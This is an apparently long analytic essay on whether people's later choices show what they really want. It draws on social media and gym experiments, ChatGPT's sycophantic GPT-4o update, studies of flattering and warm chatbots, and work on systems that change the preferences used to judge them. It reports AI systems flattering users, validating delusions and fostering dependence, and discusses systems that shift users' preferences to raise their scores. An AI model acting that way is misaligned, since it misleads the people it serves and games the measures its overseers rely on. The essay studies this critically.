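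The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a way to set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before temptation arose. When they reached a limit, some people could extend it immediately, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. Nobody earned anything by using the limits, yet 89% of the group set one strict enough to affect them at some point, and more than three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had one. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

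A limit does nothing for someone whose evening choices always match her plans, and it hurts her if an evening turns out differently from what she expected. Someone who wants a limit therefore probably expects to do something she would rather not do. Participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. People with neither limits nor payments also predicted their future use fairly accurately, underestimating it by only about six minutes a day, or 4%.

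### From minutes to a share of use

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, about twice the reduction they observed when they offered limits. They derived the rest of the estimate from a model of habit.

In the model, when people have their phones in their hands, temptation makes them act as if an hour online were worth more than they thought beforehand. The researchers assume that the limits removed all of this temptation, so they take the drop of 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks of limits as its immediate effect on use.

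They use the payments to express the temptation in dollars. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so if demand is linear, a price of 2.50/0.93 = $2.68 an hour would reduce it by a full hour. Reducing it by 24.3 minutes would take a price of about $1.09 an hour, which is how much more an hour seems to be worth in the moment.

Temptation also has a delayed effect, because extra use now strengthens the habit. The researchers estimate the strength of the habit from the way the effect of the payments faded, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12. Their estimates imply that each minute of regular daily use sustains about 0.49 minutes of further use. Removing temptation therefore saves 24.3 minutes directly, then 0.49 times as much through a weaker habit, then 0.49 times that amount, and so on:

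$$24.3\times(1+0.49+0.49^2+\dots)=\frac{24.3}{1-0.49}\approx 48\text{ minutes a day}$$

Forty-eight minutes is 31% of 153.

About half of the 48 minutes is therefore a projection, and one result counts against it. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices. Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. One is that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely because many participants could extend them. People also spent about half of the time they saved through limits on other apps on the same phone.

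The experiment shows that people use social media more than they planned to. As with present bias, calling the difference a self-control problem assumes that their plan, rather than their later choice, reflects what they want.

Individual effects also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates the effect of self-control problems at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

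### Choosing after a month away

The payments reduced people's use without stopping it. In an experiment published in 2020, Allcott and Gentzkow, with Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer, tested a complete break. In autumn 2018, they asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group of those who would accept roughly that much or less to deactivate their accounts.

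The group that left spent about an hour a day less on Facebook. Their scores on a well-being index rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the group that stayed, which is a small effect. If scores are normally distributed, a random person who had left would outscore a random person who had stayed about 52.5% of the time. Several weeks after the break, people who had left were using the Facebook mobile app about 22% less than the others. The break also reduced by up to 14% the payment they asked for to stay off another four weeks.

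Before the break, people had to imagine a month without Facebook. Afterwards, they had recently lived both with and without it, so their choices were better informed. The drop in price suggests that the original figure partly reflected habit, or a mistaken idea of what the month would be like. But even with a drop of 14%, someone who had asked for $100 would still want $86, so most of Facebook's apparent value remained after the break.

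The break may also have changed what people wanted. After a month without replies, friends may write less often, which would make Facebook less useful to return to. Some people may have adapted, like Elster's fox, by deciding that they had not missed much. The later price deserves more weight than the first, but we can't assume that the two differ only because people corrected their errors.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applies the same design to AI assistants. The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who used it for at least 15 minutes a day, met the other criteria and would give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked the assistants for a randomly chosen group, and the researchers checked people's use again two weeks after the final survey. Requiring everyone to accept $40 makes the experiment affordable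 but excludes the people most attached to their assistants, whose choices are perhaps the least free.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants did a daily task for 21 days, either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and were then free to stop. Four weeks later, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. The researchers treated continuing as a sign of habit, but it could just as easily be a sign that people liked the games.

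### Leaving alone or leaving together

Someone who takes a break from a social media platform alone may still be under pressure to return, because everyone she knows is still there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024) tried to measure this pressure among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on four weeks without the platform in three situations, and told them their answers could determine real payments.

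| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and other students stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves after researchers have asked other participating students to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| She decides whether all participating students leave, including herself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and third rows measure different things. Let *u*(1) be the value to her of using TikTok while others use it, and *u*(0) the value of staying off it while others use it, both compared with a situation in which nobody uses it. Then

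$$\text{price to leave alone}=u(1)-u(0),\qquad \text{price for everyone to leave}=u(1)$$

For the average TikTok user, *u*(1) is −$24 and the difference is $55, so *u*(0) is −$79. TikTok's presence on campus makes her worse off, but she would be much worse off if she were the only one without it. She is right to stay, given what everyone else is doing, but it would be a mistake to conclude from her voluntary choice that she is glad to have TikTok.

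The result is clearer for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave the platform, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The median Instagram user would need to be paid $10 to agree to everyone leaving, but the average valuation of Instagram is still negative because some users dislike it strongly. Among non-users, 83% would pay for a collective break from TikTok and 56% for one from Instagram.

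*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports why people stay on a platform they would like to see deactivated. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of the Instagram users in this position and 40% of the TikTok users. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, where missing out should matter less, and found that people valued the apps even when everyone would lose them. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without map apps.

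The collective break never took place. Bursztyn and colleagues had told students that it might happen if two thirds of their university signed up, but no university reached that share. Instagram participants had put the chance of the break happening at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. A bigger concern is who took part, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to. The answers also depend on the question, as 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week campus-wide break but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok.

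In the middle row of the table, about 70% of students still wanted payment to leave once most others were leaving, so seeing friends leave would not be enough to make most of them follow. This is surprising because people who stayed only because others did should have wanted little or no payment. Some may have liked having access to something that other students lacked, or used the platforms mainly for information from elsewhere. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person prefers to stay whatever the others do, although many would be happier if everyone left.

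The value of a platform's alternatives also depends on what other people do. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps considerably more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. A person who leaves by herself can download a rival app, but her friends probably won't be on it.

### Paying not to go to the gym

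Later behaviour can also show that a plan was too optimistic. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. The pass would have saved them an average of $600 over their membership.

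At $70 a month, the flat fee is worth paying only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. The obvious explanation is that members expected to go more often than they did. Quartz's *the surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes an experiment in which 836 new gym members predicted that they would go three times a week, on average. They went twice in the first week and about once a week after eight weeks. Offering some of them $30 or $60 gift cards for nine visits in six weeks made no significant difference.

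The missed visits show that the forecast was wrong, but they don't show whether the members were wrong about what they valued. A member who goes once a week may still think that exercise matters, and may even have chosen the flat fee so that she could never use the cost of a visit as an excuse to stay at home. An AI system would have been wrong to predict that she would go three times a week, but it might have been right to infer that she wanted to exercise more.

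A gym could learn more by showing a member her attendance record and asking her to choose again. If she switches to a ten-visit pass and is content to go once a week, she probably no longer wants or expects to go more often. If she books a trainer who will be annoyed when she doesn't turn up, she still wants to go more often. In the phone experiment, by contrast, participants predicted their use almost correctly and still wanted to limit it, so better forecasts alone would not have solved their problem.

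### Whether people really want limits

If overuse were a serious problem, more people would probably try to limit it. When Allcott and colleagues recruited their participants, only about 5% were already using an app to limit their phone use. A third said they were not at all interested in limits, and 42% thought they used their phones the right amount. Participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of limits, or 20 cents a day. People may also enjoy an hour of videos but say afterwards that they regret it, perhaps because regret sounds more respectable.

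Participants gave up 39% of their social media use for $2.50 an hour, so much of that use can't have been worth a great deal to them, and neither can the evenings they would have gained by cutting back. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at about 22 cents a day, close to what people would pay for the limits. The 2026 policy brief puts the total for the United States at about $20 billion a year. People can use a platform more than they want to and still be much better off with it than without it. The brief cites estimates that individual platforms provide American consumers with benefits worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

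Low demand for limits is weak evidence that people don't need them. In the model, someone pays for a limit only if she expects to be tempted. A person who overuses her phone but always expects to use it less tomorrow won't pay anything. On average, participants underestimated their temptation by about a quarter. Other people may know they need help but expect the limits to fail, since most phones let people override them immediately.

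Demand for limits also depends on how they are offered. The surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal, and Allcott and colleagues think that just providing the feature would have had less effect. Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, but this is a less convincing explanation for limits people kept for weeks after the last survey. It would be unreasonable to question whether taps on a video reflect what a person wants but not ask the same about limits.

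### A practical test

These experiments suggest testing how free a choice is by checking whether it survives a break, a changed default, or the departure of other people. The maker of the reading app could test the effect of a break by withholding clips from a random group of users for a month and then restoring them. If those users afterwards opened far fewer clips than other users, habit had probably sustained some of their earlier choices. The maker should also withhold essays from a second group, because people may be slow to return to anything they have gone without. Clips would look unusually habit-forming only if clip use fell by more in the first group than essay use fell in the second.

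The app could test the effect of the default by opening on a page where essays and clips are equally easy to choose, instead of playing a clip. If a user's choice switches whenever the default does, it is weak evidence of which she prefers. To test social pressure, the app would have to ask users about everyone leaving together. Most of the students wanted payment to leave even when others were leaving, so watching whether a user stays after her friends have gone could fail to show that she wishes everyone would leave.

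A choice can pass the test without being free. A heavy smoker may return to cigarettes after a month without them, so a strong addiction could look like a settled preference. A choice can also fail for harmless reasons, such as when someone finds something she likes better during the break. The results are seldom a clear yes or no. After the Facebook experiment, people used the app about a fifth less, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as keeping their original choice.

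Like other randomised experiments, the test gives an average across users rather than a result for each one. Letting users set their own limits would help identify those who overuse the app, but it would miss those who don't realise they need a limit.

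## Chat assistants: user ratings, return rates and regret

Makers of chat assistants can easily collect two records of what users think, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down they give an answer and the dates on which they come back. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares whether people leave having done what they came for. It doesn't measure success by clicks or time spent, since a short visit often means that the product worked. It also tracks whether people come back each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

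This is a version of the later-choice test. Users don't have to come back to ChatGPT, so those who do presumably got something from it the last time. But a few months before OpenAI published that statement, return rates had been higher for a version of ChatGPT that the company began to withdraw after three days.

### The April 2025 update

In spring 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been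 limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

OpenAI then tried several candidates on small numbers of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the result in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off, because it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and it chose HH based on the users' response.

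HH reached all users on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

That promise implies that the mistake was collecting feedback too early. This is a fair description of the thumbs, which people press moments after reading an answer, but it fits the return rate less well. A user who came back the next day had made a later, voluntary choice, and those choices also favoured HH. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say how large the difference was or how long the test ran. Perhaps people would have tired of the flattery within months, but HH was not available for long enough to find out. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, the later results did diverge from the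 early ones.

The complaints didn't show what most users wanted either, because they came from the most vocal users. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company now says it should have given more weight to its testers' unease. It has committed to blocking a launch over such concerns even when user tests look good. That policy is sensible, but it lets the company's judgement overrule its users' later choices.

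The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, had a similar fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times uncovered nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An average return rate can reveal little about these problems, whether or not ChatGPT caused them. If all those users had left, the rate would have fallen by at most 0.07 percentage points, and some people in crisis were coming back every day for many hours.

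OpenAI had also run a month-long study of 981 people with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round, but in either case heavy use was poor evidence that someone was doing well. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, which OpenAI did not do until months later.

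### Asking for GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", as the older models disappeared from an account once it received GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some said they had stopped paying. Within a day, Altman agreed to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had access to it, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* quotes Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

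*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common either reaction was among ChatGPT's users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers a much larger set of posts, found a similar mixture of companionship, practical support and complaints about notice and choice.

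There is a good case for treating the demand as a free choice. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, so many of the protesters knew it well, and they had seen its replacement. Nobody pressed them to ask for it, and cancelling a subscription takes more effort than most choices that companies record. Some of their reasons were unrelated to affection. One person quoted by Lai had used the model as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

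However, GPT-4o may have helped to create the preference for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can influence people until they actively oppose its removal. Carter's theory of subsequent consent excludes approval that results from the interference itself, and a similar rule would exclude some of these demands. The protesters were also poorly informed about GPT-5. Many posted within hours, and Altman said in an update reproduced by Willison that the system for choosing between versions of GPT-5 had broken on the first day, making it seem "way dumber".

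Each answer is right about some people. The business owner's demand is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was the better tool for that work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and called the old model "a friend of my heart". That is strong evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether the friendship was good for the user. OpenAI may still have owed both of them notice and a choice, because people can be entitled to choose something even when their choice is poor evidence of what benefits them.

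Altman said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o. Usage data would be more informative than the protests because it would include people who never post. But the comparison would be uneven because GPT-5 was the default and people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI could have given a random group GPT-5 for a month, then offered them both models equally. Anyone who still chose GPT-4o would at least have known both, although attachment to GPT-4o can last longer than a month.

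Return rates continued to matter to the company. Psychiatrists who compared the models in October found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Advice that takes the user's side

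The GPT-4o episode doesn't show whether flattery changes people's judgement or only pleases them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On Reddit posts where other readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

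They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as justified or as unjustified. An earlier preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives these differences between people who received agreement and people who received disagreement:

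| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the advice | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the chatbot again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

An engineer who chose between the two chatbots by user ratings, or by whether users intended to return, would pick the one that left people less willing to repair a relationship.

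The comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot instructed to find fault. A friend giving advice would usually fall somewhere between the two chatbots. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so some participants may have been correct to feel more confident. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that the confidence was misplaced, since other readers had judged them, but participants had less at stake. The researchers also asked about future use without observing it, and such predictions can be far off, as they were for the gym members who expected to visit three times a week.

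Participants described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so they rated its advice without realising that it would have approved of almost anything. The researchers told them this after collecting the ratings. Asking for a second rating at that point would have taken another minute and shown whether people still wanted the agreeable chatbot once they knew. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift when sycophancy becomes visible.

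### Liking less, wanting more

Ratings and return visits can also diverge with repeated use. Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking and wanting separately in a randomised trial. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of an openly available model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and behaved as if it were building a friendship.

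After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so if both trends had continued, they would have met about twelve sessions later. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions after a month.

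Measures of wanting moved in the opposite direction. People with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended than people with cold versions did, by 6 points on average, and the gap widened over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in the future was also 6 points higher. Yet they felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the estimated difference in emotional health between the two groups was zero, with a margin of error of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations.

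Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than growing attachment. Kirk and colleagues also let everyone choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. On average, people who had warm versions were about as likely to say goodbye as those who had cold ones.

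The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would fall into this group if each person's two trends were random and unrelated. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When warm versions used to discuss personal matters were compared with cold ones used to discuss politics, there was about one more for every 11 people.

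The warm versions of these chatbots would lose most of their early advantage if OpenAI judged them by a month of ratings, but they might keep it if OpenAI used return visits, since people can return because they want to use a chatbot as well as because they like using it. Kirk and colleagues could not test this directly because they set the schedule for participants' visits.

### Ratings after people have acted

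Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence of regret in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to do this.

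Anthropic's study used about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe for beliefs. For actions, a typical pattern was a user who repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and sent Claude's words unchanged. Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 was severe for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

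The researchers checked the model's grades against human labels, and over 95% were within one level of the human grade. With only four levels, that is a lenient standard, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

For user ratings, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations in which people had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also looked for signs that the person had adopted a false belief or acted on the assistant's advice, including remarks such as "I regretted it instantly."

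| What the conversation could distort | Ratings where there was potential for harm | Ratings where there were signs that harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The two columns describe different conversations, and nobody in the study rated the same conversation twice, so the comparison cannot show whether people change their ratings after acting on bad advice. Part of the result also follows from the method. The study used expressions of regret as one sign that a conversation belonged in the last column, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. That column would also miss anyone who regretted sending a message but never told Claude. Asking the same users for a rating immediately and again a week later would avoid both problems.

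People who seemed to have acted on a false belief, for instance by ending a relationship, still rated the conversation favourably. Most still held the belief, so they had no reason to think the advice had been bad. Waiting longer would help only if something changed their minds.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. A person who writes badly may rightly be glad to have Claude draft a difficult letter. The researchers can identify conversations where someone handed over a decision, but they usually can't tell whether that person would endorse the choice to do so.

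They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The reward model was less biased towards such answers than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably avoid them.

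### What waiting adds

Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister and asks an assistant to write her sister a message. The assistant tells the user she is right and drafts an angry message. She presses thumbs-up and sends it, and her sister stops speaking to her. She then returns to the assistant every evening for a week to talk about the quarrel. Her rating reflects how the advice felt before she used it, and her return rate has gone up because the advice failed. If she blames her sister, she may still give the assistant a good rating a month later.

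Regret reflects the advice's effect on her more closely, but she will feel it only if she notices the damage and connects it with the message. She might do so if her sister later told her that an apology would have ended the quarrel. Her second judgement would then be better than her first because of what she had learned, and how long that took would hardly matter. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, a few minutes were enough because buyers found out whether the television had the feature they needed.

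Time can still correct some errors without such information. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the warm chatbots' early appeal faded over four weeks. But people also became sadder to stop, so a longer delay made one signal more accurate but may have made return visits a worse guide to what people enjoyed. A longer delay also gives an assistant more opportunity to change what its user wants, which matters if its training rewards that kind of influence.

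OpenAI's other stated measure, whether people did what they came for, is more promising than the return rate, but it also depends on when and how the company asks. If asked at the end of the first conversation, the user would say yes, because she came for a message and got one. A week later, the company could ask what happened when she sent it before asking her to rate the advice.

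## Systems that change the choices used to judge them

A system can score well against later choices by predicting them or by changing them. Suppose a system has to predict whether each of 100 users will choose A or B. Sixty want A and forty want B, so predicting A for everyone scores 60%. The system can raise its score to 90% by identifying 30 of the users who want B and predicting B for them. It can also reach 90% by predicting A for everyone and getting 30 of the users who want B to choose A. The score would also rise to about 90% if 33 of the users who want B stopped using the service, because 60 of the remaining 67 want A.

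Scoring against later choices treats all of these systems alike. The 30 people who switched to A could have chosen B, and each counts as a correct prediction. Someone who knew that 60 users started out preferring A and 40 preferring B would notice that 90 now choose A, but the starting shares are often unknown. Influence can also raise the score without changing the overall shares, if the system leads more of the younger users to prefer A and more of the older users to prefer B.

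### Displayed predictions and repeated training

A recommender system's predicted rating can influence the rating a person later gives, which is then used to check the prediction. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, had them watch a television programme, and asked for their own rating straight afterwards. The experimenters had raised or lowered some of the predictions. People's ratings moved towards the number they had seen, and the shift was roughly proportional to the distortion. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just repeating the last number they had read.

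Displaying predictions before collecting ratings makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and that a displayed prediction pulls her rating 30% of the way towards itself. If the system predicts 5 stars, she gives the film 3.6. The prediction was wrong by 2 stars, but the recorded error is only 1.4. The same 30% reduction applies to every film, so the company will always underestimate its errors.

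Rating a film takes little effort, and people might change their rating without liking the film more. Adomavicius and colleagues later tested willingness to pay for songs and found that randomly assigned recommendations changed it too, even when people had to listen to a sample before naming a price.

Recommendations can also change choices without changing tastes. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked an item based on both how much she expected to like it and how high it ranked in her list. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one based on what each user would enjoy.

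The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that either had picked. Two people who have each read ten articles, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. When they trained each recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect faded. When they retrained the recommenders at every step on all the choices so far, the choices grew steadily more alike than under the ideal recommender, without a matching gain in benefit to users. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's.

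The cause is a feedback loop. The system recommends an item, some people pick it partly because it is near the top of the list, and the next round of training treats those picks as evidence of taste. Chaney and colleagues point out that tests on such data favour any new system that resembles the one that collected it. Their example is MovieLens, the source of the film ratings that Anwar and colleagues used. The site recommends films according to the tastes of similar users, so its records will tend to favour other systems that do the same. The choices in the simulation were a biased record of what people wanted even though nobody had been persuaded.

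### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt called the general problem performative prediction. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. A forecast of heavy traffic can keep drivers off a road, and a forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail.

The reading app offers a simple case. Let *p* be the app's forecast of how often its user will open an essay, and suppose that it gives essays more prominence when the forecast is higher. As a result, she opens one on a share *q* of evenings, where

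$$q=0.2+0.5p$$

Her answers at sign-up suggested 80%, so the app starts with that forecast, and she opens an essay on 60% of evenings. The company retrains the app on those evenings. It now forecasts 60%, and she opens essays on 50%. The next forecasts are 50%, 45% and 42.5%, and they approach 40%, where forecast and behaviour agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining converges to one if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex.

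At that point the forecast passes any test against later choices, but the 40% describes the user and the app together. If she responded more strongly to what the app features, several different forecasts could each prove accurate. For example, if she opens essays on 90% of evenings when the app features them and on 10% when it features clips, forecasts of 90% and 10% would each be exactly right.

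A stable forecast is also not necessarily the one with the best score. Write *D*(*m*) for people's behaviour when model *m* is in use. Then

$$\text{stable: } m=\arg\min_{m'}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(m)}[\text{error}(z,m')],\qquad \text{optimal: } m=\arg\min_{m'}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(m')}[\text{error}(z,m')]$$

A stable model is the best one for the behaviour it has already produced, while an optimal model is the best once its own effect on behaviour is included. Suppose the company scores the app each evening by the square of the difference between *p* and what happened, counting 1 for an essay and 0 otherwise. With *q* as above, the average error is 0.2 + 0.1*p*. The stable forecast of 40% has an error of 0.24. A forecast of zero is plainly wrong, since she still opens an essay on one evening in five, but its error is lower, at 0.20, because hiding the essays makes her more predictable.

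Some forecasts become false when people act on them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Past patients with asthma had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the model to treat such patients less, the forecast would have become false. Later outcomes would at least expose that mistake, whereas they would match a self-fulfilling forecast and so reveal no error.

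### Whose reward counts

Many systems are trained to please people rather than to predict them, and then it matters which version of a person does the judging. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for this. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts step by step. In the standard version, each action leads to a new state with some probability, and one fixed reward function scores every step. The new version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including her beliefs and moods:

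$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle,\qquad T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

*S* is the set of external states, Θ the set of cognitive states and *A* the set of actions. *T* gives the probability of each next external and cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and different reward functions may score the same action differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

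Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His rewards at each step are:

| Bob's state at the time | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Bob uses the system for three days, starting in his natural state. If the system does nothing, he scores it 10 each day, for a total of 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories every day, he scores it −100 on the first day, but by the second day he has changed, and he scores it 100 on both the second and third days, for a total of 100. A system trained to maximise his satisfaction as he experiences it will therefore convert him.

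Bob's initial self would add up the same three days differently, and so would his final self. The three ways of scoring are

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0},\qquad U_{\text{moment}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t},\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$$

where every term scores the action taken at step *t*, and θ_H is his state when the period ends.

| Over three days | Initial self | Self at each moment | Final self |
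|---|---|---|---|
| System does nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| System shows conspiracy theories | −300 | 100 | 300 |

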